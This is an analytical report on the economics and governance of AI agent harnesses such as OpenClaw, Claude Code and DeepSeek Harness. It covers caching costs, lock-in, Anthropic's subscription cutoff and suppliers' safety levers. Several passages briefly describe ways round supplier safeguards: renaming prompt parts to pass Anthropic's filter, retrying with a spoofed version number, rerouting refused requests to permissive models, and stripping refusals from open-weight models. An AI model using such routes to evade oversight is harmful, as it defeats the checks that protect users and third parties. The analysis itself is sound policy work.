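The evidence on cost is stronger. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the whole history at each step. Suppliers charge by the token, which is a fragment of a word. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 50-step job resends about 2.4 million tokens of history and a 100-step job resends about 9.9 million, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the input. The harness also sends its own instructions and tool descriptions every time. Liu and Han measured these at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

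Suppliers offer a large discount on text they have just processed. If a new call begins with exactly the same text as the last one, the supplier can reuse its earlier work, which is called caching. Suppose input costs $3 per million tokens, or $0.30 if cached, and output costs $15 per million. A job with 1 million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens then costs $3.15 without caching, of which $0.15 is for output. With all of its input cached, the same job on the same model costs $0.45, one-seventh as much.

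Real jobs fall in between, because new text can't come from the cache. Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, give a formula for the average price of an input token:

p_eff = p × (1 − h × (1 − κ))

Here p is the full price, h is the share of input read from the cache, and κ is the cached price as a fraction of the full price, which is 0.1 in the example. The investor Tunguz, in *Aftermarket Harnesses*, puts Claude Code's cached share at about 96%. At that share, the input costs about $0.41 and the whole job $0.56. If the share falls to 90%, the job costs $0.72, or 29% more.

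The harness largely determines h. If the harness puts the current time at the top of the text, the beginning changes at every step, and the supplier charges full price for everything that follows. Writer, the company that employs Ali and colleagues, designed its harness to keep fixed material at the front and changing material at the end. In one repeated call, 7,876 of 7,886 tokens came from the cache.

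But the supplier sets κ, the price of a cached token as a fraction of the full price. Liu and Han report a κ of 0.287 for GLM-5.3-Flash bought from its maker and 0.033 for V4-Flash bought from DeepSeek. At those ratios, the fully cached job in the example would cost $1.01 and $0.25 respectively. Suppliers can also charge for storing text in the cache. Arjmandi's July 2026 price table lists a storage charge of $6.25 per million tokens for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and none for GPT-5.5. A supplier's price change can therefore shrink a third-party harness maker's savings, even if its caching is excellent.

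Ali and colleagues measured how much a better harness saves by running 22 office tasks on six models, first in Writer's old harness and then in its new one. Cost per task fell by 41%, from about $0.21 to $0.12, and every model became at least a third cheaper to use. Quality went from 0.78 to 0.81, which they treat as no change. Their cost formula uses one price for all input, so the saving seems to come from sending fewer tokens, not from caching.

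The result is decent evidence that a wasteful harness costs a lot, but it doesn't show that the new harness is cheaper than other companies' harnesses. All the authors work for Writer, which sells the new harness. They compared it only with the company's earlier product, which resent a system prompt of roughly 49 KB on every turn, and they ran that baseline once. The most expensive task, a multi-step research task, became 46% cheaper, but its score fell from 0.80 to 0.60.

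Comparisons between different companies' harnesses point both ways. Arjmandi estimates that deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness with Opus, and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's with GPT-5.5. Even the direction is uncertain for Anthropic, because 58 runs left no usage record. Depending on where that missing spending belongs, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3. (An August version of the paper had reported 2.6 and 1.8 for the two suppliers, and Arjmandi withdrew those figures after finding an accounting error.)

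By contrast, *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that the developers' own harnesses cost more to use than Pi, a third-party harness. On 120 tasks, Claude Opus 5 cost $114 in Claude Code and $70 in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra cost $113 in Codex and $77 in Pi. Liu and Han found that with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 40-fold difference in token costs between harnesses whose success rates were at most 8 points apart.

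Customers can save money by choosing a harness carefully, but they can often get those savings from a harness that someone else owns. A supplier that sells flat-rate subscriptions has more at stake. It collects the same fee however many tokens a subscriber uses, so an outside harness with poor caching reduces its margin. That may be part of why Anthropic limits outside harnesses.

### What makes a customer stay

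A company can also gain from owning a harness that customers find hard to leave, even if it is no better or cheaper than rival harnesses. Suppose the business owner from the earlier example wants to replace OpenClaw. Her bill-paying skill is mostly plain text, so it should work elsewhere with small changes. But she would have to reconnect WhatsApp and her bank, and either move the agent's records about her suppliers or lose them. She would also have to rewrite her permission rules in the new product's format and check that they still work.

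Safety settings make it harder to switch harnesses. A deployer who has written forty careful rules has more to lose by switching than one who lets the agent do anything. As a result, a careful deployer may stay with a harness even after its maker has become careless.

In *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, Messer (2026) compares this kind of lock-in to Oracle's databases. Companies wrote decades of business logic in PL/SQL, Oracle's extension of the standard database language, SQL. Only Oracle's databases could run PL/SQL, so leaving Oracle meant rewriting that code. The article is an opinion piece by an entrepreneur who works with companies on such decisions. The comparison fits hooks and plug-ins better than skills. It also assumes that moving software takes people a long time, which is less true now that coding agents can do much of the rewriting.

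Messer's chart shows the share of large companies using three or more model families rising from 68% to 81%. If customers already mix models, a supplier can't count on its model to keep them, so it has more reason to try to keep them through the harness.

The harness's owner also chooses which model gets the work. Most users probably keep the default model, so its supplier makes another sale with each step of a long job. The owner can send easy steps to a cheap model or move all its users to a different supplier, which gives it some bargaining power over prices. A supplier with its own popular harness doesn't face this pressure.

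That control is weaker when users can leave easily. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a team that asked Claude Code and Codex to review the security of its own open-source project. One stopped early, and the other wanted to switch to a less capable model. The team moved the job to OpenWorker, an open-source harness, with the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, and carried on. This team had a legitimate purpose. But someone with a bad one could make the same move, at about the same cost. (OpenWorker was also the project under review, so the team already knew it well.)

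Finally, a harness produces useful training data. A session record contains the request, each tool call, any errors, and often whether the user accepted the result. A model supplier already receives much of this when it hosts the model. The harness owner may also learn what happened later, such as whether the user undid the change after an hour, but only if the harness sends that information back and the user permits it. The foundation behind OpenClaw doesn't get this benefit from its popular harness because it collects almost no data by default.

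Cursor combines the two businesses. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, inside its own harness, so that each suits the other. Cursor has relied on open-weight models from Moonshot, a Chinese company, but is now training new models from scratch.

Training a model for a particular harness can also create lock-in. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on sessions from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while the original models' scores varied far less. Anthropic's models don't seem to depend on Claude Code in this way so far, given how well Opus 5.5 did in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. If they did, outside harnesses would be at a serious disadvantage.

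### Charging for the harness or giving it away

Whether a company charges for its harness depends mostly on what else it sells. A company that sells use of its models benefits from offering a free harness because it brings more agents to those models. A company without its own model has to make money from the harness, either by charging a subscription or by adding a margin to the price of the models it resells. Both kinds of company face extra costs if they run the harness on their own servers, because they must pay for machines, storage and support around the clock.

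Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from Claude Code and Codex mainly through model use. The costs Arjmandi calculated for both harnesses are all token charges, with no separate charge for the harness. At July 2026 list prices, a solved task cost about $3.10 in Claude Code and $2.88 in Codex. In Claude Code, 75% of the cost went on giving the model its context, which the harness assembles (58% for reading cached text and 17% for storing text in the cache). The other 25% went on output.

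Writer has its own model, Palmyra, but it sells the harness as part of a platform for large companies and also supports other suppliers' models. Ali and colleagues calculate that a customer with a million tasks a month would save $90,000 a month by moving from the old harness to the new one. This is a vendor's estimate based on 22 tasks. If it's roughly right, the saving also limits how much extra Writer could charge for the new harness, at least to customers who care only about cost.

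DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, has gone furthest in giving its harness away. It released DeepSeek Harness on 13 August 2026 under the MIT licence (noze, *DeepSeek Harness*, 2026), which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness* lists the price as "$0 + model usage", and users can connect the harness to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and others.

Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's harness had 1.54 million daily users in the week to 4 November, up from 271,000 in the week to 30 September. They used about 92 trillion tokens a day, or around 60 million each. Much of that is presumably repeated history that DeepSeek bills at its low cached price, but it is still a very large amount of model use from a free product. DeepSeek also says that there are about 35,000 third-party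 plug-ins and that about 60% of active users have made or installed at least one.

All of these figures come from DeepSeek, and the user count covers only people who connect to its own servers. It excludes anyone who runs DeepSeek Harness with Claude or with a model on a private machine. The true number of users is therefore higher, and DeepSeek may have little idea by how much. If a government asked DeepSeek to warn every user about a dangerous flaw, the company might be able to reach only its model customers.

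DeepSeek has also given up control over how people use the software. It describes a design in which "everything is a plugin", including the models, the tools, the sandbox and the agent loop. Users can replace any of these by changing a configuration file, so DeepSeek can ship a strict sandbox as the default but can't make anyone keep it.

DeepSeek may recover some control through plug-ins. It wants Harness to become the operating system of the agent era, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026). It plans an official plug-in marketplace and a support scheme that would reward plug-in authors with free tokens. Anyone can quickly copy the code, but a copy wouldn't bring the plug-in authors or their users with it.

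### Can rivals copy a harness?

The harness's code, at least, is easy to match. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested a minimal harness that gave the model only a command line. On 100 tasks, it was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex, and more accurate with some models. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek's harness, which was new this summer, solved 21 of their 45 hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, within the range of the three established products.

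Years of refinement don't seem to produce much of a lead either. When Liu and Han replaced Claude Code with a release from a year earlier, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result. They also cite a study which found that 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain in score and nearly doubled token use.

AI is also making it cheaper to build a good harness. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), a model adapted a harness to each combination of task and smaller model. The researchers kept the best of three runs, each with a $20 budget, so a tailored harness cost at most $60. A company that spent months tuning its harness by hand can't expect that work to keep it ahead for long.

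Tunguz, an investor, accepts that a supplier can get very good caching by designing the harness, cache and model together, but argues that an outside harness can match it, as he thinks Cursor has. He also claims that outside harnesses improve performance, but relies on figures that Endor Labs published in April, before the ranking reversed with Sonnet 5. His point about caching still seems sound, because the techniques are public. Ali and colleagues say they took several of Writer's caching techniques from Claude Code or checked them against it.

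A rival can't as easily copy a customer's stored memory, working connections and permission rules, or their habit of opening a particular app. It also can't copy the prices and terms that a supplier gives its own harness. The objection therefore refutes the idea that a harness is valuable as a piece of engineering, but most of the switching costs remain. Those costs could also fall if harnesses adopt common formats for memory and permissions, or if agents become good at moving a user's setup between products.

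### Can models absorb it?

The other objection is that models will learn to do what harnesses now do for them. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026), an opinion piece, makes this case. In October 2022, a technique called ReAct used written prompts to lead models through a repeated loop of reasoning, acting and looking at the result, because they weren't trained to do this. In spring 2023, AutoGPT and similar projects gave models full autonomy and mostly failed. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, which had learned to reason in training. Claude Code followed in February 2025, and McAteer credits its success to models that could finally run the loop themselves. Engineers could then delete much of the code that had guided the model.

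McAteer expects this to continue until the harness exists mainly to manage human attention, by deciding what a person needs to see and approve.

Some evidence supports the argument that a harness loses part of its value as models improve. In Liu and Han's test, removing Claude Code's file-editing tools made almost no difference to Opus 5, and neither did removing its command line, because the model found another way to do the work. Shortening old tool results also helps much less when a model can take in more text.

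Ali and colleagues found that their new harness improved quality most for the strongest models and slightly lowered the average score of the weakest one. This doesn't fit the view that strong models have already absorbed what a harness does, because they should then have gained the least. But the pattern comes from only six models and one harness, built by Writer, whose own model had one of the two biggest gains. A likely explanation is that models absorb old harness functions while harnesses add new ones that only strong models can use well, such as handing part of a job to a second agent.

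Functions also differ in whether they can move at all.

| Function | Can it move into the weights? | What has to stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and choosing the next step | Yes, and much of it already has | A program that runs the loop and can stop it |
| Using tools | The skill can | The tools, and the list of those the agent may use |
| Deciding what to keep from a long history | Largely | The full record |
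| Remembering one user's affairs | Hardly, since it would mean retraining for each user | Files the user can read, correct and delete |
| Judging whether an action is risky | Partly | A gate that acts on the judgement |
| Permissions and credentials | No | The rules, the access tokens and their expiry dates |
| Isolation, spending limits and logs | No | The sandbox, the counter and the record |

Permissions can't move into the weights because they depend on decisions that people make after training. The business owner may allow payments of up to £500 today and withdraw that permission tomorrow, while the same weights serve millions of other people who have made different decisions. Training can usefully teach a model to respect the limits it is given, but someone still has to record each limit and supply it to the model. The bank will also check the access token, whatever the model was trained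 to do.

Training a model to follow a rule makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't make it impossible, and anyone can remove the rule from an open-weight model with further training. So Shaket's argument for keeping enforcement in infrastructure holds even if McAteer is right about nearly everything else.

If the absorption argument is correct, future harnesses will do less to make agents capable and will consist more of permissions, credentials, isolation and logs. These functions matter most for safety, but companies may find it harder to make money from them. Strict permission checks don't raise benchmark scores, and users may choose a product because it interrupts them less. Large companies that need audit records will pay for control, and Writer already advertises its usage tracking as an audit trail. It's less clear that small businesses would pay for control.

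Functions that can't move into the weights can still move to the model supplier's servers. OpenAI's servers already run web searches for Codex, and a supplier could host the agent's memory, credentials and permission gate in the same way. The gate would remain separate from the model, so it could still block the model's actions when the model went wrong. But the supplier would own both, and a deployer changing suppliers would have to replace both.

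## Can a model supplier enforce safety in harnesses it does not own?

A supplier can decide whether an outside harness gets its model, what that access costs, and which requests the model will refuse. It can't set the harness's permission rules or check that the sandbox is on. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw, a popular harness, under its flat-rate plans, which showed how quickly a supplier can change its terms. But its reason was capacity, not safety, and users who didn't want to pay more could switch to other models.

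### The supplier's levers

A supplier sets terms of use before anyone sends a request. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers agents as well as chatbots, and *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of forbidden uses, such as tracking people's online activity without their knowledge or consent. Anthropic's consumer terms also ban automated access unless the company explicitly permits it or the user has an API key, a code that identifies the account when other software sends requests to the model.

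Terms have little effect unless the supplier notices when someone breaks them. In a policy passage quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic promises that its Safeguards Team will enforce the rules through detection and monitoring. If the supplier finds a breach, it can close the account.

Rate limits and prices control how much an agent does. A rate limit can slow a runaway agent that makes thousands of calls, but it also slows a useful agent that makes as many. A higher price discourages casual use, but probably not a fraudster who expects to earn more than the tokens cost.

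The supplier can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, which works in any harness. Anthropic adds classifiers, separate programs that decline requests in restricted areas such as hacking. According to *Anthropic*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation, when a classifier declines a request from a user with an API key, Anthropic passes the request to another Claude model that it recommends for that kind of refusal. If that model also declines, OpenClaw reports an error and doesn't try any other model the user has set up.

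This supports Anthropic's decision, but OpenClaw's developers chose to do it. The code is open, so anyone can change it to send refused requests to a more permissive model. Anthropic's rules also forbid running tool calls that a model wrote before a classifier stopped its answer, but Anthropic depends on the harness to discard them.

### What the supplier can see

The supplier receives all the text that the harness sends to its model, including the user's instructions and the results of earlier tool calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API. About 80% of the calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible.

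These figures are reassuring, but they are a model's guesses from incomplete evidence. A human might review the agent's work somewhere that Anthropic can't see. A harness's prompt could also describe a safeguard that isn't working.

Anthropic could not reliably connect separate API requests into sessions, so the researchers studied each tool call on its own. One request can still contain a lot of history, because harnesses resend the conversation. But if one sub-agent reads a payroll file and another emails a summary of it, the supplier may receive two conversations that both look harmless.

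The supplier also can't see what the harness does with a tool call unless a later request includes the result. For example, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place. It also believed that many apparent data thefts were security tests, so banning every account that seemed to be stealing data would ban many security testers.

Anthropic could analyse only its own traffic. Someone could ask Claude to write an ordinary-looking part of a program and have another company's model write the harmful part.

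Even identifying the harness can be hard. OpenClaw's documentation describes a way to connect using a token from a Claude plan, where OpenClaw reports a Claude Code version number. Anthropic uses this number to decide whether to offer newer models. If Anthropic rejects the number as too old, OpenClaw retries with the one named in the rejection. A version check like this can prevent compatibility problems, but it is weak evidence of which program is running.

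### How Anthropic changed its subscriptions

Claude's individual paid plans cost between $20 and $200 a month in spring 2026, and some subscribers used them to run OpenClaw agents day and night. Anthropic had been trying to restrict this since the start of the year. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (凤凰网, 2026), a change on Anthropic's servers suddenly stopped OpenClaw, OpenCode and other outside tools from working with Claude subscriptions. In mid-February, Anthropic revised its terms to allow subscription logins only in Claude Code and on its own website.

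On 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would stop covering outside harnesses the next day. In an email to subscribers, reproduced in *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, Anthropic said the policy applied to all such harnesses but enforcement would begin with OpenClaw. Subscriptions still covered Claude Code and Cowork.

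Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that people could still use Claude in OpenClaw after the change if they paid for what they used, either with an API key or through an add-on called "extra usage". Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on extra usage bought in advance, and refunds.

Cherny gave capacity as the reason. He wrote that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and API. VentureBeat (2026) adds that outside harnesses often used caching poorly, so they cost Anthropic more to serve.

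Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its "closed harness" and then shutting out open source. He and the investor Dave Morin had tried to change Anthropic's mind but, by his account, only delayed the cutoff by a week. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) also reports that Steinberger credited Cherny with softening the cutoff's impact, and that Cherny contributed code that improved OpenClaw's caching.

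The rules then became confusing. Later in April, Peter Steinberger wrote on Hacker News that Cherny had publicly allowed outside tools to work through Claude Code's command line, but that Anthropic was still blocking parts of OpenClaw's prompt. He said people could get past the filter by renaming a few things, but he refused to do that. If he's right, the filter mainly stopped developers who were trying to follow the rules.

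On 13 May, Anthropic announced that plans would cover outside harnesses again from 15 June, but through a separate monthly credit of $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. Anthropic would deduct usage from the credit at API prices, and unused credit would expire each month. Many users saw this as a cut. Theo Browne, a developer and YouTuber, warned that people who used their subscription in certain outside tools would get 25 times less out of it.

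The credit never took effect because Anthropic paused the new system on 15 June, about two hours after announcing that it had started. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic said it was reworking the plan "to better support how users build with Claude subscriptions" and promised advance notice of any future change.

What a subscriber pays now seems to depend on how the harness reaches Claude.

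| Route to Claude | What the user pays |
|---|---|
| The user's own API key | API price per token |
| The user's own copy of Claude Code, which the outside harness runs | Nothing extra within the plan's limits |
| The plan's login, without going through Claude Code | Price per token, as extra usage |

OpenClaw's documentation describes the first two routes. The third comes from a notice in the Pi harness, which was reproduced in July in a personal blog post, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026). Anthropic's help page *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* is less precise. Its June update says only that "third-party app usage" still draws on subscription limits.

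In Claude Code's legal terms, Anthropic forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own products or sending requests through their users' plans. It may enforce this without notice. Users may still sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code themselves.

Since October, some plans have also included a monthly API credit. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 for Max subscribers, at most $500 for a team, and nothing for Pro subscribers. An OpenClaw user on a Max plan could presumably spend the credit through an API key.

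None of this gives Anthropic much control over OpenClaw's safety settings. According to OpenClaw's documentation, when OpenClaw runs Claude Code, approvals for Claude Code's own tools "remain under OpenClaw control". A request can therefore pass through Anthropic's harness while another project's software controls tool approvals.

### What the change cost one user

In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst at the firm describes how their Claude Max plan stopped covering a personal assistant that ran on OpenClaw. The analyst used the assistant heavily for coding, reviewing documents and summarising large archives. Paying by use would have cost $25 to $50 a day.

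Over 30 days, that comes to between $750 and $1,500. Max plans started at $100 a month in August, according to ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, and the larger one cost $200 in the spring. The metered price was therefore about 7 to 15 times the cheaper plan, or 4 to 8 times the dearer one. (Anthropic's loss on such a user may have been smaller, because its API prices presumably include a profit.)

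The analyst switched the assistant to Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model. This cut the cost about 20-fold, to roughly $38 to $75 a month, and required no new hardware. The analyst kept the Max plan for serious coding but decided the assistant didn't need Anthropic's better models.

One heavy user can't represent everyone, but the case shows that a supplier can make its model too expensive to use in a harness while the harness remains affordable with other models. Anthropic kept the customer but could no longer monitor the customer's assistant.

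### Google restricted OpenClaw and OpenAI welcomed it

In February, before Anthropic's April announcement, Google cut off people who were using OpenClaw with a login for Antigravity, Google's coding product. Some of them paid $250 a month. Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind blamed "malicious usage" that had slowed the service for others, but accepted that some users hadn't known they were breaking the terms.

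Some users also reported losing their entire Google accounts, but Google told VentureBeat that it had cut off only their access to Antigravity. A notice in a Google forum thread, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, later announced an automatic unban for everyone affected. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Google kept its ban on using outside tools with an Antigravity login but added clear steps for restoring accounts.

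OpenAI did the opposite. On 2 May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that people could use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenClaw. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor with its own agent, announced the same arrangement two weeks later. According to the software company Manifest, an OpenAI executive said that two other outside harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, already made up 10% of Codex traffic.

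This was also a commercial decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend* describes it as a bet that OpenClaw's users would become paying ChatGPT subscribers. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported that, after Anthropic announced its May credit, Altman offered new business customers two months of free Codex use. If one supplier tightens its rules, for capacity or safety reasons, a rival can gain customers by not doing the same.

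### Why the cut-off wasn't a safety measure

Anthropic's April rule applied regardless of what an agent did or how well its owner had secured it. An agent with no sandbox and full access to someone's email could keep running if its owner paid by the token, while a carefully restricted agent lost its coverage.

The rule may still have affected safety. Paying for every step gave owners a reason not to leave agents running all night, but it also gave them a reason to move to models that Anthropic can't monitor. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

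A supplier could use the same power for safety. The Next Web reports that in January researchers disclosed a critical flaw in OpenClaw that let any website a user visited run code on the user's machine. OpenClaw fixed the flaw, but many people were still running old versions in May. OpenAI could have let subscriptions work only with patched versions, but Altman's announcement mentioned no such condition.

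A dishonest user could get around a condition like this by faking the version number, as OpenClaw's exchange with Anthropic's version check suggests. But most people with an outdated version aren't hiding it and have probably just forgotten to update, so the condition could still protect many of them.

### Switching models, or doing without a supplier

OpenClaw's documentation lists subscription-style options from OpenAI, Qwen Cloud, MiniMax and Z.AI as alternatives to Claude. If Anthropic bans a user, that user can therefore switch to another model and keep the same harness, skills and chat connections.

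Open-weight models reduce the supplier's power further. In late March, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) described how users could keep their agents running without Claude, either by paying a company to run an open-weight model or by running one on their own hardware. Hugging Face distributes such models and gains from the switch, but the Forrester analyst's experience suggests that paying a company to run one is easy.

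A company that hosts an open-weight model still receives the requests and could refuse them, but it can't stop the customer from using the same model through another host. If the model runs on the user's own machine, no supplier can monitor requests, raise the price or close the account, and the user can remove any trained refusals.

Running a capable model at home isn't easy for everyone. The analyst's graphics card had only 24 gigabytes of memory, and an Apple desktop with 256 gigabytes had a delivery wait of about five months. For now, many people who leave a large supplier will probably choose a hosted model, but a well-funded criminal group can buy the hardware.

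A supplier has the most power to enforce safety when a task needs its best model. In April, The Decoder judged that Anthropic probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic because its models were the strongest available. A refusal from Anthropic would be a serious setback for someone who needs a model that strong to find new software flaws, but a scammer sending thousands of emails could probably use a weaker one.

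### When one company owns the model and the harness

A company that owns both the model and the harness can enforce more. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish instead of looking at isolated tool calls. Its researchers could measure, for example, how often users interrupted the agent. If a new model started ignoring interruptions, Anthropic would be much more likely to notice in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, which it does not own.

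Anthropic can also design the model and harness together. It trains Claude to stop and ask when it's unsure, and Claude Code does so over twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. If training doesn't prevent a mistake, the harness's permission gate may, and Anthropic can send users an improved version of the gate. But Anthropic can't see work that users give to another company's agent.

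The same company also has a commercial reason to keep other harnesses out, and safety would be a convenient justification. Anthropic didn't use that justification in April. Google came closer when Mohan called the use of outside tools "malicious", although VentureBeat notes that Google didn't present its restrictions as a security matter. Google's complaint was about how many tokens people were using.

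Anthropic's rules for companies that include Claude Code in their own products are consistent with both a safety motive and a commercial one. The companies may not modify Claude Code, and each user must sign in and pay with their own account. The ban on modification could protect users because it keeps Anthropic's permission checks intact. The rules also stop the companies from reselling Claude and keep customers paying Anthropic or an approved cloud provider.

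There is good evidence that capacity was a real concern in April. Google also complained about capacity, and Anthropic's restrictions began before Steinberger joined OpenAI, so they can't have started as retaliation for his move. Anthropic also improved OpenClaw's caching and kept selling it Claude by the token, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were trying to destroy OpenClaw.

But capacity doesn't fully explain why the rule depended on who made the harness. Anthropic already had usage limits, and could have lowered them for everyone or charged more for requests that made poor use of the cache. Instead, it protected its own products and put the burden on users of other harnesses. That was a reasonable business decision, but Steinberger had grounds to call it exclusion.

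If a supplier shuts out a harness citing safety, it should be able to name the missing protection and readmit the harness once its makers add it. The condition should be one that any harness maker can meet, such as running commands in a sandbox by default, rather than a requirement to use the supplier's own harness. Competition law may also limit such exclusions.

A model supplier can inspect the code of its own harness and control its updates, but it can't confirm from the requests it receives that the sandbox in someone else's harness is switched on. An honest supplier might therefore trust only its own harness, and a supplier trying to exclude rivals would do the same. An independent auditor could help distinguish the two suppliers by testing every harness, including the supplier's own, against the same published standard. An audit could check a harness's code and default settings, but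 not the settings each owner later chooses.

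## What happens to control when a laboratory hires the founder and the project becomes a foundation?

OpenAI employs OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, donates to the non-profit foundation that now runs and develops the project, and has an internal team working on it, but doesn't own it. Steinberger still seems to have the final say on how the software works, so anyone who wanted to change its default settings, for example to make every new installation run commands in a sandbox, would probably have to persuade him.

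### From weekend project to foundation

Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, had spent 13 years on his own software company before he started OpenClaw as a weekend project. Its public code repository dates from 24 November 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that the project was first called Clawdbot, became Moltbot after trademark pressure, and later became OpenClaw. According to The AI Corner, the pressure came from Anthropic, which emailed to demand a new name. By 30 January the repository had about 117,500 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and about 16,600 forks, or copies of the code in other people's accounts.

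In February, Steinberger spent a week in San Francisco talking to the major AI labs. Fortune's *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (2026) reports that he had caught the attention of Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. On 14 February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. The next day, Altman wrote that OpenClaw would remain an open-source project "that OpenAI will continue to support" (Fortune, 2026).

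Steinberger explained the decision on his website. He could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company, but he had built a company before and didn't want to do it again. He wanted to make an agent "that even my mum can use", which he thought would need access to the newest models and research, and more work on safety. He also wrote that OpenAI had made strong commitments to let him spend time on OpenClaw.

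The foundation took another five months. In early March Dave Morin, an investor helping to set it up, discussed the plans on a podcast. The show notes, This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026), say that Steinberger "retains directional control". Volunteers were still running the project and, The Information reported, trying to keep up with its technical and logistical demands. OpenClaw's contribution guide from that spring lists Steinberger as "Benevolent Dictator", a half-joking open-source term for a founder who has the final say. A copy of OpenClaw's security policy from around March names a security lead but offers no reward for reporting flaws, because the project had no budget for one.

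The foundation launched in July as an American charity with six engineers and four other staff. It claimed in its announcement that people were creating 4.5 million new "claws" every week. That rate would produce more than 230 million a year, so many are presumably repeat or automated installations. The figure is hard to check because OpenClaw collects almost no usage data.

By the end of August, public interest in OpenClaw had fallen well below its March peak, according to *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026). But developers were busier than ever. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) counts 933 contributors to the new version, which contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. Franzen describes the new version as a move towards companies, with stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions, and better auditing.

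The project seems to have kept that direction. Red Hat became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). OpenClaw's release *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full backups. In a November interview, The New Stack's *OpenClaw at one* (2026), the foundation's chief architect, Vincent Koc, discussed the first year and the effort to win over large companies. If that effort succeeds, the foundation's choice of defaults will affect many people who never chose to install OpenClaw.

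### Why hire the founder instead of buying the project?

In an acqui-hire, a company hires a project's founder or team without acquiring the project itself. OpenAI had very little to buy in OpenClaw, because the project's MIT licence would have let the company turn the code into a closed product without asking Steinberger.

But OpenAI couldn't copy Steinberger's reputation among developers or his authority over the project's next steps. In an interview quoted by The AI Corner, he said that anything you build can be forked or cloned, but "your name cannot." He was talking about personal reputation, but this also explains why a company might pay a lot to hire the developer of free software.

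Hiring is also fast. Steinberger describes one week of meetings before his announcement. Before a purchase, OpenAI's lawyers would have wanted to know who owned the contributions of hundreds of volunteers.

Liability is another likely reason, although OpenAI hasn't given it as one. A company that buys a business usually takes on the legal claims against it. If OpenAI had bought the project and shipped it under its own name, people harmed by another flaw like January's would have had an obvious and rich company to sue. Hiring the founder leaves the code with the project, although a company can still be responsible for what its employees do at work.

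Steinberger told the news agency AFP, in an interview summarised by Claw Times, that a large company would have killed OpenClaw in review. If he's right, a developer working alone could release something that a lab's own reviewers would have stopped, and a lab could then hire the developer once the software was popular. Other developers may conclude that they won't be rewarded for caution. But the hire also brought OpenClaw security help it couldn't afford in the spring. OpenAI has since used Codex Security, its tool for finding flaws in code, to harden OpenClaw.

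### Acqui-hires and merger review

Merger law mostly concerns one business gaining control of another's shares or assets. An ordinary employment contract transfers neither, so a company that hires a founder may not have to notify a competition authority.

The best-known case is from March 2024, when Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection, an AI start-up, and most of its roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Authorities in the UK and the EU both treated the arrangement as a merger in substance, but their reviews ended differently.

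In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it had the power to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection, because Microsoft had gained Inflection's team and know-how as well as the licence. It then cleared the deal because Inflection wasn't a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter much.

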